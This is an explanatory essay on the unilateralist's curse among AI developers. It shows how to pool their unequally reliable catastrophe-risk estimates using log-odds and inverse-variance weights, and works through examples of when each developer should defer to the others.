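# Precision-weighted pooling of unequally reliable AI risk estimates

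## The unilateralist's curse and its assumption of equal error

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people or organisations can each act, without the others' consent, in a way that affects everybody. If each relies on its own judgement of whether the action would do good, the action is taken too often, because a single overoptimistic judgement is enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the standard model. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the world's temperature drops by almost 1°C. This can happen even if all twenty want what is best for the world and disagree only about what that is.

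AI developers are in a similar position when several of them could release a system that might cause a catastrophe. In many fields, other institutions catch an individual's mistakes. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argued that a researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thought the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies, and named future AI as an example of all three.

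In the standard model, every actor's estimate has the same amount of random error. There is little reason to expect this of AI developers, who may differ in how much they test their systems and how carefully they turn the results into a risk estimate.

### The model

Suppose N actors are each considering the same step, whose true value to the world is V. Each actor's estimate is V plus an independent error, and F(x) is the probability that such an error is no larger than x. A naive actor proceeds whenever its estimate is above zero.

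Now let V be negative, so that the right decision is to hold back. An actor holds back if its error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which happens with probability F(−V). For nothing to happen, all N actors must hold back, and since their errors are independent the probabilities multiply. The chance of wrongful action is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes wrong is 29% with two actors, 40% with three, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues say that it passes 50% at four actors, but the formula gives 49.9% at four, so it first passes 50% at five. As N grows, the chance tends to 1 unless errors have an upper limit and V is so bad that no possible error could make it look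 good. In an endnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that this is the only exception.

The opposite mistake is rare. If V = +1, all the actors must err on the side of caution before the world loses a good thing, and with five actors that happens about once in ten thousand cases. (Where any one actor can block a step, as with a veto, the signs reverse and the group is too cautious.)

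The curse can occur even when no one is selfish or optimistic on average. As the group grows, the average of its independent estimates settles close to V, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, moves further above V.

The same thing happens in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins, often paying too much. A rational bidder would allow for this by bidding less, but people often don't. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports bids from experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, in which buyers made offers to a seller. Where the set-up invited a winner's curse, the mean bid was 3.78, against about 3.00 for buyers who correctly infer what a successful bid implies. In a set-up that invited the reverse mistake, people bid too little, 0.74 against about 1.00. Where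 the set-up invited neither mistake, they bid almost exactly right, so the errors don't seem to come from a general tendency to overbid. These were bids for private gain in a laboratory, which is quite different from a decision about AI, but they suggest that some people do behave like the naive actor.

### From value to risk

A developer deciding on a release is more likely to have an estimate of risk than of V. To convert between them, let B be the benefit of releasing, p the probability of catastrophe, and L the loss if catastrophe follows, including any benefit it would wipe out. The expected value of release is then B − pL, which is positive when p is below B/L. We can call this ratio the action line. If the loss would be twenty times the benefit, the action line is 5%.

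Say three developers share that line and estimate the risk at 3%, 8% and 12%. The first developer releases, although the estimates average nearly 8%. Because a low risk estimate favours action, as a high estimate does on the value scale, the lowest risk estimate in the group determines the outcome for everybody.

Where the line should lie is a matter of values as much as of fact. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction. The answer is to go on as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is no greater than the extra growth. With growth of 10% a year, and a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, the line is 10/6, or about 1.7% a year. A risk of 1% passes and a risk of 2% fails. (Jones describes these two risk figures as "completely made up".)

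The tolerable risk also falls as people get richer, because a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra consumption. How fast it falls depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. At a 1% yearly risk, under one common assumption, society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in total. Under a more cautious assumption, it stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. As Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, the accepted risk in the cautious case rises from 4% to 25% or more if AI also halves mortality.

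*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) arrives at a far higher risk threshold. Its simplest model compares 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to about 1,400 with it. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means the risk p must be below about 97%. This calculation counts only people already alive, and someone who also cares about future generations could set the threshold much lower.

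These figures are on different scales, since Jones's line is a yearly risk and Bostrom's is for a single gamble, but they show how widely well-meaning people can differ without anyone making an error. If two developers both put the risk at 3%, but one has an action line of 5% and the other of 1%, they will still disagree about whether to act after averaging their risk estimates. In the original model, V covers disagreement about both the risk and the action line. Isolating errors about risk requires assuming that the developers share an action line.

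The curse model leaves out rivalry, which is a separate reason to proceed. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A developer who thinks this way may release a system while believing that the risk is above the acceptable level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls one of its results a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. In that model, actors who fear catastrophe and trust a rival's safety work less than their own become readier to move first. They would do so even if every estimate were exact, so better pooling does little to solve the problem. Pooling could still matter at the margin. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of states racing to build superintelligence,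 pausing becomes a state's best response once the potential loss from catastrophe outweighs its expected gain from the race, and a state has to estimate whether that threshold has been crossed.

### Noise, bias and the scale of measurement

Probabilities are awkward to average because a step of one percentage point from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, while the same step from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. A common solution is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 50% is 0, 10% is about −2.2 and 1% is about −4.6. The step from 1% to 2% has a length of 0.70, and the step from 50% to 51% a length of 0.04. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) models experts' forecasts as log-odds with normally distributed errors. This keeps every probability between zero and one, however large the error.

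The curse applies directly to risk estimates, with the distance of the true log-odds above the action line replacing the distance of V below zero. If the line is 5% and the true risk is 12.5%, that distance is almost exactly 1, which matches the case of V = −1. The true risk is then two and a half times what the developers would accept, but with unit noise each has a 16% chance of estimating it at under 5%. With four developers, the chance that at least one releases is about one half.

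An estimate can miss the truth in two ways. One is noise, the random part of the error, which would average out over many independent attempts. If a team assesses the same system three times from scratch and gets log-odds of −2.7, −2.2 and −1.7, or risks of about 6%, 10% and 15%, the scatter is noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Precision is one divided by the variance, 1/σ², so halving σ quadruples the precision. This team's precision is 4, and a team with σ = 1 has a precision of 1.

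Bias is the part of a team's error that does not average out over repeated estimates. If the true risk is 10% and a team's estimates centre on 5%, its bias is about −0.7 on the log-odds scale, where a negative value means that the team understates the risk. A precise team can still be biased, because precision measures only how closely the team's estimates agree with one another.

Mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. A team with a bias of −0.7 and noise of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74. An unbiased team with noise of 0.8 has a mean squared error of 0.64, so it is more accurate overall despite being much less precise.

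Forecasting researchers draw the same distinction. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) splits a forecast's error into bias and noise and recommends treating them separately. *Bias, Information, Noise*, an analysis of four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, adds a third component, how much valid information forecasters extract from the world. The 2014 paper also notes that some researchers treat a forecast as an estimate of a "true" probability, while others treat it as an estimate of the outcome itself, which is one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. It favors the outcome because the idea of a true probability is controversial. This is a difficulty for applying the curse model to risk, because the model needs something like a true risk for the estimates to scatter around.

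Bias can make the curse worse or partly hide it. Bostrom and colleagues note in the 2013 version that optimism makes wrongful action more likely even with a single actor, an effect separate from the curse. Pessimism can offset the curse in medium-sized groups, but as long as large errors remain possible, each additional actor still raises the chance that someone acts.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in such a situation should reduce their likelihood of acting alone until the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to comply. The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, which may settle the disagreement, though talking is sometimes burdensome and sometimes leaves people disagreeing as much as before. Where they can't talk, each can ask what the step would be worth if its own estimate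 were the most favourable in the group, and so require a higher estimate before acting. Or they can "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their beliefs but deferring in what they do, for instance to a majority vote or to a single member who decides for all.

### Where equal error enters

In the formula 1 − F(−V)^N, the assumption is in the exponent. Raising F(−V) to the power N means multiplying together N identical factors, and the factors are identical only because every actor's error follows the same distribution F. If actor i has its own distribution F_i, the chance of wrongful action becomes

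P = 1 − F₁(−V) × F₂(−V) × … × F_N(−V).

This is easy to repair for naive actors, but the repair changes who is likely to act. If V is still −1, and three actors have noise of 0.5 while a fourth has noise of 2, each of the first three wrongly acts about 2% of the time and the fourth 31% of the time. The chance that somebody acts is 35%, and the noisy actor is among those who act in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. With unequal noise, the most favourable estimate tends to come from the same actor each time, whereas with equal noise chance determines whose it is, and it will probably be someone else's next time.

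The remedies also depend on the assumption of equal error, and they are harder to repair. When the actors share everything, Bostrom and colleagues have them act on the group's best joint estimate, which an endnote in the 2013 version gives as the plain average. With normal errors, the best-fitting V minimises the sum of (xᵢ − V)²/σᵢ², where xᵢ is actor i's estimate. This V is the plain average if all the σᵢ are equal, but if they differ, less accurate estimates should get less weight. The correction for actors who can't talk likewise uses one F and one threshold for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues justify this common strategy in another endnote on the grounds that the actors know they are identical. A majority vote also counts every actor equally. If one member decides for the group, the choice of member affects accuracy unless all members are equally accurate.

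The 2013 version of "The Unilateralist's Curse" acknowledges that real actors are likely to have different prior beliefs, overlapping information and no firm idea of how many others there are, and that allowing for this would make the model far more complex. It does not include differences in noise among these complications.

When σ varies between developers, the model leaves three questions open. The first is how much weight each risk estimate should get when the group combines them. The second is who should defer to whom, both when the developers can compare estimates and when they can't. The third is what happens if the weights are wrong, which could be because nobody knows the σs, because the most consistent developer is also biased, or because all the developers have made the same mistake.

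## What noise means in an estimate of AI risk

The size of a measurement's noise has a clear meaning when someone can repeat the measurement. A surveyor who measures a wall ten times can calculate that size, σ, from the spread of the readings. No one can repeatedly measure the chance that a particular AI system will cause a catastrophe, because a developer releases the system at most once. Whatever happens next is weak evidence about whether the risk was 1% or 10%.

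The curse model also needs a "true" risk. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) provides a usable definition, which is the best probability that anyone could derive from all the information the forecasters hold between them. This probability isn't a physical property of the system, and it can lie well away from 0% and 100% because some uncertainty remains even with all that information. The definition assumes that ideal analysts with the same information would agree on one number, which people with very different starting assumptions might dispute.

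### Where the scatter comes from

Given that target, σ could describe how much equally informed judges differ. Ten assessors who read the same safety report will probably give ten different numbers. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* questions this interpretation on the grounds that it requires forecasters who all apply the same procedure to the same data and differ only through many small mistakes.

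A single judge can also answer the same question differently from one day to the next. This inconsistency is hard to measure in people, who remember their last answer, but easy to measure in AI forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked the same language model each of 965 questions about news events five times. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (one if the event happens, zero if it doesn't), so lower is better. Single answers from the untrained model scored 0.186 on average, and the median of the five scored 0.179. The five answers drew on identical information, so the gain came from reducing the effect of the model's inconsistency.

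Estimates also vary because assessors make different modelling choices. Two careful people may, for example, choose different past events as analogies for an AI catastrophe. Whether the error from such a choice counts as noise depends on who repeats the assessment. If one team repeats it and always starts from the same analogy, its estimates will agree closely and the analogy's error will look like bias. If many teams each choose an analogy independently, the same error will partly average out, so it counts as noise. A developer that measures its σ by rerunning its own assessment therefore misses part of the noise that matters when several developers pool their estimates, and will overestimate its precision.

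### Why log-odds suit small risks

If the true risk is 1%, an estimate can be at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high. Baron and colleagues point out that this asymmetry pushes the average of noisy probabilities towards 50%. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so estimates can err equally far in either direction. For example, estimates of 0.14% and 6.9% are each two log-odds units from 1%, on opposite sides. Their average is 3.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 1%.

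The advantage doesn't always show up in forecasting data. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters on questions with known outcomes. The plain average of probabilities was at least as accurate as both members in 66% of pairs, and the average of log-odds in 61%. But the Brier score barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% loses 0.00008 points on average, while one who says 41% when the true risk is 50% loses a hundred times as much.

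Log-odds also cannot represent a forecast of exactly 0%, so researchers replace it with a small positive number. One of the two studies of human forecasters described below used 0.01%, and the other used 1%. The replacement makes little difference for most geopolitical questions, but for catastrophic risk, a floor of 1% would erase much of the disagreement among estimators.

### The bias, information and noise model

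Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers developed the BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to find out why some forecasters do better than others. In the model, an event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, past and future, is above zero. Call this sum Z*, scaled so that its variance is 1. Each forecaster picks up some relevant signals and some irrelevant ones, and forms a reading Z. Three quantities then describe the forecaster:

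- Bias is E[Z] − E[Z*], the average amount by which the reading is too high or too low.
- Information is Cov(Z, Z*), which runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything.
- Noise is Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*), the variation in the reading that has nothing to do with the outcome.

In their coin example, somebody tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads, which is 25% for anyone who has seen neither toss. A forecaster who learns the first result will answer 0% or 50%, and this variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 36%, which is bias. Another mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one and also answers 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise. The informed forecaster and the noisy one give the same spread of answers, so distinguishing them requires comparing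 their answers with the outcomes.

The model therefore needs many events with known outcomes. Satopää and his co-authors took them from the US intelligence tournaments of 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people forecast questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Their main analysis covers forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, and each comparison uses 87 to 191 questions. The organisers tried three ways to improve accuracy: a tutorial in probabilistic reasoning, teamwork, and picking out the top 2% of forecasters each year to work together as "superforecasters". The table shows how much each method lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

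| Comparison | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained forecasters | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, trained forecasters | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

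Noise reduction accounts for 45% to 89% of the improvement in each row. The tutorial's designers meant it to correct biases, but nearly all of its benefit came from making people more consistent. The model also implies that removing all noise would cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about half. Removing all bias would cut them by about a quarter, as would supplying all missing information.

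"Noise" here includes overconfidence, because random error pushes forecasts too far from the base rate. The authors accept that noise could also include systematic effects their model leaves out. The model assigns one noise level to a whole group, so it can't show whether one member is more precise than another. The authors also consider it "arguably impossible" to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event, such as an AI catastrophe.

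If noise is such a large part of error, averaging should help a great deal. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the model to several ways of combining the tournament forecasts. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by 0.07. It also pulled forecasts towards 50% and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, leaving a net improvement of about 0.05. Averaging on the probit scale, which like log-odds has no floor or ceiling, removed noise with almost none of this damage, but left the forecasters' shared bias unchanged.

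The balance between bias, information and noise can be different in AI forecasters. Turtel and colleagues, who include Satopää and Tetlock, trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on news questions with known outcomes, using five different scoring rules as rewards. Lower bias improved the untrained model's Brier score by 3.7% to 6.6%, and better information improved it by 1.3% to 3.7%. The effect of changes in noise ranged from a 2.6% improvement to a 1.6% worsening. One likely reason for this pattern is that training corrected a tendency to guess too high, since the trained models gave many more low probabilities. Noise may therefore have dominated in the human tournaments partly because of how those forecasters learned and worked. A developer that uses AI systems to assess risk shouldn't assume that averaging many runs will remove most of the error.

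Turtel and colleagues also note that a noisy forecaster with little bias is useful when someone will average many forecasts, while a consistent one is better when someone will act on a single forecast, as naive actors in the unilateralist's curse do.

### Averaging estimates or adding evidence

In the curse model, each estimate is a noisy reading of one quantity. Averaging is the right approach for such readings, with weights if some are noisier than others. But people can also disagree because they have seen different evidence, and then an average can be badly wrong.

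Suppose two people both start at a risk of 1%, and each finds evidence that moves them to 5%. Their average is 5%. In terms of odds, each has gone from 1:99 to 1:19, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 99/19, or about 5.2. If the two pieces are independent, somebody who knew both would multiply by 5.2 twice and reach odds of about 0.27 to 1, which is a risk of 21.5%. With x₀ as the log-odds of the shared starting point, or prior, and xᵢ as each person's estimate, the rule is

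combined log-odds = x₀ + Σ(xᵢ − x₀).

The two estimates alone don't show which method applies. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* demonstrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it come up heads. Both now put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The right combined answer is also 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips.

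Whether developers' estimates are treated as noisy readings of the same evidence or as based on independent evidence can affect the combined risk more than anything else. The three developers in the earlier example estimated risks of 3%, 8% and 12%, with an action line of 5%. If these are noisy readings of the same evidence, averaging them on the log-odds scale gives about 7%. If instead all three started at 1% and hold independent evidence, the combined risk is 78%, because even the developer at 3% has found something worrying. If they hold independent evidence but all started at 20%, each has found something reassuring, and the combined risk is 0.6%. Whether the same three estimates justify a release therefore depends on where the developers started and how much of their evidence overlaps.

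Forecasting researchers usually deal with this by extremizing, or averaging the forecasts and then pushing the result further from 50%. Baron and colleagues multiply the log-odds of the average by a constant a, which is the same as replacing p with pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). They argue that sensible people hold back when they know they are missing information. If everyone says 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than 60%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) uses a single parameter of this kind to pool forecasts and tests the method on data from more than 1,300 experts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method.

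Extremizing usually moves the average away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction for a rare catastrophe. With a = 2.5, a value Baron and colleagues use as an illustration, a pooled estimate of 5% becomes 0.06%. But the two people who started at 1% had both found evidence of danger, and the correct combined estimate was 21.5%. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving the average away from the base rate instead, which would raise the estimate in this case. It also reports that on several public data sets its method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases.

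How far to push the average away from the prior depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. If the evidence is identical, the average should not move, and if there are N independent pieces, its distance from the prior in log-odds should be multiplied by N. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) derives a compromise factor for unknown overlap. The factor approaches √3, or about 1.7, as the number of experts grows. The alternative is to fit the factor to past forecasts, but *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that this adds one more number for the analyst to choose. Fitting also requires a record of outcomes. Peng and colleagues fitted their pooling weights to hundreds of resolved questions, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

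Developers probably fall in between, because they read much of the same published research but each has private test results. Satopää and colleagues suspect that people forecasting distant events are about equally ignorant, in which case most disagreement is noise and averaging works well. Equal ignorance is less plausible for a company that has spent months testing its own system. As a practical solution, developers could share the evidence and agree on a base rate before anyone gives a number, so that any remaining disagreement is more likely to be noise. In the tournaments, plain averaging did relatively better among forecasters who had worked in the same team than among those who had worked alone.

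### Why noise matters to a single actor

Noise affects the release decision even when there is only one estimate. The expected value of a release depends on the expected probability of catastrophe, and noise raises that expectation when the stated risk is small.

Suppose a developer's assessment gives 1%, with log-odds noise of 2, and the developer had no prior view of the risk (a flat prior on the log-odds scale). The true log-odds then follow a normal distribution with a mean of −4.6 and a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of the probability lies between risks of 0.14% and 6.9%. The true risk is as likely to be above 1% as below it, but it could be much further above 1% than below it, so the average risk is about 4.4%. With noise of 1, the average would be 1.6%. If the action line is 2%, a developer with noise of 1 should release and one with noise of 2 should hold back, although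 both have an estimate of 1%.

More testing can change the expected risk. If the noisier developer ran four independent assessments and their average log-odds still corresponded to 1%, its noise would halve and its expected risk would also fall to 1.6%.

This result depends heavily on the flat prior. Noise is a reason for caution only when the prior doesn't already strongly favour a low risk. In the BIN model, a forecaster who knew how noisy their reading was would move it towards the base rate, and would move it further the noisier it was. If the developer had started with a prior centred on 0.1%, also with a standard deviation of 2, the same assessment would imply an expected risk of about 0.8%. With a prior centred on 10%, it would imply about 6.7%.

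The correction also applies only to a raw reading. If a developer's 1% is an overall judgement that already allows for what its tests might have missed, raising it to 4.4% would count the same uncertainty twice. The BIN model assumes that forecasters make no such allowance, because their noise would otherwise be impossible to detect from their forecasts. Anyone using another developer's risk estimate has to find out whether it already includes this allowance.

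## Pooling by inverse variance and who should then defer

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have each assessed the same system and compare their risk estimates before anyone releases it. Their errors are independent and unbiased, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 on the log-odds scale, so their precisions are 4, 1 and 0.25. These numbers are only illustrative.

The plain average is a poor choice for this group. Its variance is the sum of the three variances divided by nine, or 5.25/9 = 0.58, so its noise is 0.76. The developers would do better to use A's estimate alone, but that would discard the information in B's and C's estimates.

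### Deriving the weights

Let the pooled estimate be Σwᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is developer i's log-odds and the weights wᵢ sum to one. Each estimate centres on the truth, so the pool does too, and its mean squared error is simply its variance. With independent errors, that variance is

Σ wᵢ²σᵢ².

Now move a small amount of weight, ε, from developer j to developer i. The variance changes by about 2ε(wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ²). If the two products in the bracket differ, a shift in one direction or the other will lower the variance. At the minimum, wᵢσᵢ² must therefore be the same for every developer, which makes each weight proportional to 1/σᵢ². Since the weights sum to one,

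wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σⱼ²).

Putting these weights back into the formula for the variance gives

pooled variance = 1 / Σ(1/σⱼ²).

Precisions add, so the three developers have a total precision of 5.25. A's weight is therefore 4/5.25 = 0.762, B's is 0.190 and C's is 0.048. The pooled noise is 1/√5.25 = 0.436, a little lower than A's 0.5. Even a very noisy estimate adds some precision, so including it always helps if its weight is right.

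Martini and Sprenger (2015) give the same weights in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, a survey of ways to combine expert opinions. The derivation uses only means and variances, so the errors don't have to be normally distributed. But the weights are chosen to minimize squared error, whereas a release decision depends on which side of the action line the pooled estimate falls. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) notes that the same weights can remain optimal under other measures of error, given stronger assumptions about how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normal and the σs are known, the weighted pool contains everything the estimates reveal about the true risk, so no other way of combining them would support better decisions.

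The gain is easiest to see in the rate of wrongful releases. Let the action line be 6% and the true risk 14.8%, which is one log-odds unit above the line. With normal errors, the three developers would wrongly release the system this often under different rules:

| Rule | Chance of wrongful release |
|---|---|
| Each developer acts on its own estimate | 43% |
| Plain average of log-odds | 9.5% |
| Majority vote | 5.7% |
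| A decides alone | 2.3% |
| Inverse-variance weights | 1.1% |

Bostrom and colleagues compared similar rules for five equally noisy actors and found that a majority vote came close to the best possible result. In this example, the majority vote goes wrong about five times as often as the weighted pool, because B and C can outvote A.

### Averages of odds

Averaging log-odds is the same as taking a geometric mean of odds. If developer i gives odds oᵢ, the pooled odds are the product of oᵢ^wᵢ over all developers. Suppose A, B and C estimate the risk at 10%, 5% and 1%, or odds of 1:9, 1:19 and 1:99. Then 9^0.762 × 19^0.190 × 99^0.048 is about 11.6, so the pooled odds are 1:11.6 and the pooled risk is 7.9%.

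Forecasting researchers call this logarithmic pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence, weighted by each expert's quality. Inverse variance gives "quality" an exact meaning. The method also works for more than two outcomes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one forecaster gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the pooled forecast is 75%, 15% and 10%.

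An average can depend on the scale used. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that averaging temperatures gives the same answer in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but averaging estimates of an earthquake's severity gives different answers on linear and logarithmic scales. Averages of risk estimates also depend on the scale. If two equally precise developers estimate a risk at 2% and 12%, their average is 7% on the probability scale and 5% on the log-odds scale, so an action line of 6% would be crossed on the first scale but not the second.

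This problem is easy to miss in ordinary forecasting. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove that for two forecasts, averaging the probabilities, averaging the log-odds and multiplying the odds always give results on the same side of 50%. A test that only checks whether forecasts were on the right side of 50% therefore can't distinguish these methods. The threshold for acting on a catastrophic risk is much lower, and the choice of method can determine whether the pooled estimate crosses it.

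Using weights that sum to one means assuming that the estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence. Tammet and colleagues simulated pairs of forecasters to measure how much is lost by averaging log-odds that should be added, and by the reverse mistake. They scored each method by how fast a bettor who relied on it would grow their money. When the evidence was independent, averaging the log-odds lost 17% of the best possible growth. When both forecasters stated log-odds twice as strong as their evidence justified, so that averaging was correct, adding them lost 31%.

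### Counting a shared prior once

Suppose the developers also share a prior, perhaps from the record of earlier systems. If it is normal on the log-odds scale, with mean x₀ and standard deviation σ₀, Bayes' theorem treats it as one more estimate:

pooled log-odds = (x₀/σ₀² + Σxᵢ/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₀² + Σ1/σᵢ²).

A prior centred on 0.1% with a standard deviation of 2 has a precision of 0.25, the same as C's estimate. Including this prior would lower the pooled risk from 7.9% to 6.6%, which is still above the 6% line.

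In practice, each developer has probably already used the prior in reaching its own figure. If all three have, pooling their results by precision counts the prior three times and gives a pooled risk of 4.7%. The group would then release a system it should hold back, only because it overcounted a reassuring prior. With N developers, subtracting the prior N − 1 times corrects this. The combined precision is the sum of the developers' precisions minus (N − 1)/σ₀², and the prior's precision-weighted log-odds are likewise subtracted N − 1 times from the sum of the developers' precision-weighted log-odds.

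Tammet and colleagues make the equivalent correction when multiplying odds. In their simulation with a 30% prior, counting the prior twice lost about 16% of the best possible growth. The error would usually matter more for catastrophic risk, because a prior of 0.1% is much further from even odds than one of 30%.

For simplicity, the rest of the example uses a flat prior.

### Who yields when the estimates are shared

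In the first case, A estimates the risk at 10%, B at 5% and C at 1%. The weighted pool is 7.9%, which is above the action line of 6%, so the system should stay unreleased, and B and C should defer. A majority vote would favour release because two of the three estimates are below the line. A plain average of the log-odds would too, since it corresponds to 3.7%.

In the second case, A estimates 5%, B 20% and C 30%. A is the most precise and has 76% of the weight, but the pooled estimate is 7.3%, so this time A should defer.

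The reason is that the outcome depends both on each developer's weight and on how far its estimate is from the line. The table multiplies the two, with distance measured in log-odds. A positive number pulls the pool above the line and a negative one pulls it below. (The entries are rounded.)

| Developer | Weight | Case one | Pull | Case two | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.762 | 10% | +0.42 | 5% | −0.15 |
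| B | 0.190 | 5% | −0.04 | 20% | +0.26 |
| C | 0.048 | 1% | −0.09 | 30% | +0.09 |
| Pool | 1 | 7.9% | +0.30 | 7.3% | +0.20 |

In case two, A's estimate is just below the line, and B's and C's are far above it. If A had estimated 3%, the pooled estimate would have been 5.0%, and B and C should have deferred. So knowing which developer is most precise isn't enough to determine who should defer.

Each developer can work out when it should defer by comparing its precision with the combined precision of everyone else. B and C have a combined precision of 1.25, and in case two their weighted pool is 21.8%. A's precision is 3.2 times as large as theirs, so A should defer only if their pool is on the other side of the line and more than 3.2 times as far from it as A's estimate. Their pool would have to be above 10.6% if A's estimate were 5%, and above 39% if it were 3%.

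Many noisy developers can together outweigh a precise one. If their errors are independent, four developers like B have as much combined precision as A, and so do sixteen like C. A developer that is more precise than each of its rivals may therefore still have a minority of the weight. If the rivals all make the same error, pooling their estimates adds little precision.

Deference in this sense is a matter of degree. Every developer moves its estimate to the pooled value, and noisier developers generally give their own figures less weight. In case one, A moves from 10% to 7.9% and keeps its decision, while C moves from 1% to 7.9% and changes its decision. Martini and Sprenger quote the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who argued that refusing to combine opinions amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. Under inverse-variance weights, a weight of zero would require infinite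 noise, so a naive actor behaves as if its rivals' estimates contained no information.

If the developers accept the same weights and the same prior, they will reach the same pooled estimate and can disagree only about the action line. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's more general theorem that rational people with identical priors cannot disagree if their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge among them. They doubt how far this applies to real disputes, mainly because people start from different priors.

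The pooled estimates leave considerable doubt in both cases. With normal errors, the chance that the true risk is above 6% is about 75% in case one and 68% in case two. Noise also raises the expected risk above the central estimate, to about 8.5% and 7.8%, which strengthens the reason to hold back. B's 5% in case one needs a larger correction. If it is a raw reading, the expected risk is 7.3%, so B would have held back without seeing the other estimates if it had allowed for its own noise. A's 5% in case two rises only to about 5.5%, so A would still have released.

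### Sharing verdicts instead of estimates

Companies may be willing to say whether they would release a system but not what risk they estimate. Martini and Sprenger describe the best rule for combining such yes-or-no judgements when both answers are equally likely beforehand and errors are independent. Each member's vote is weighted in proportion to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that member's chance of being right.

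Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be one log-odds unit above or below the line. A's verdict is then right 97.7% of the time, B's 84.1% and C's 69.1%. The best weighted vote gives them weights of 3.76, 1.67 and 0.81, so it always follows A, whose weight is greater than B's and C's combined.

That would lead to a release in case two. The votes don't show that A is barely below the line while the others are far above it. If the developers share their figures, the less precise ones can overrule A when their evidence is strong enough. In this example, they could never do so by voting, however high their risk estimates were.

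### When a plain average is good enough

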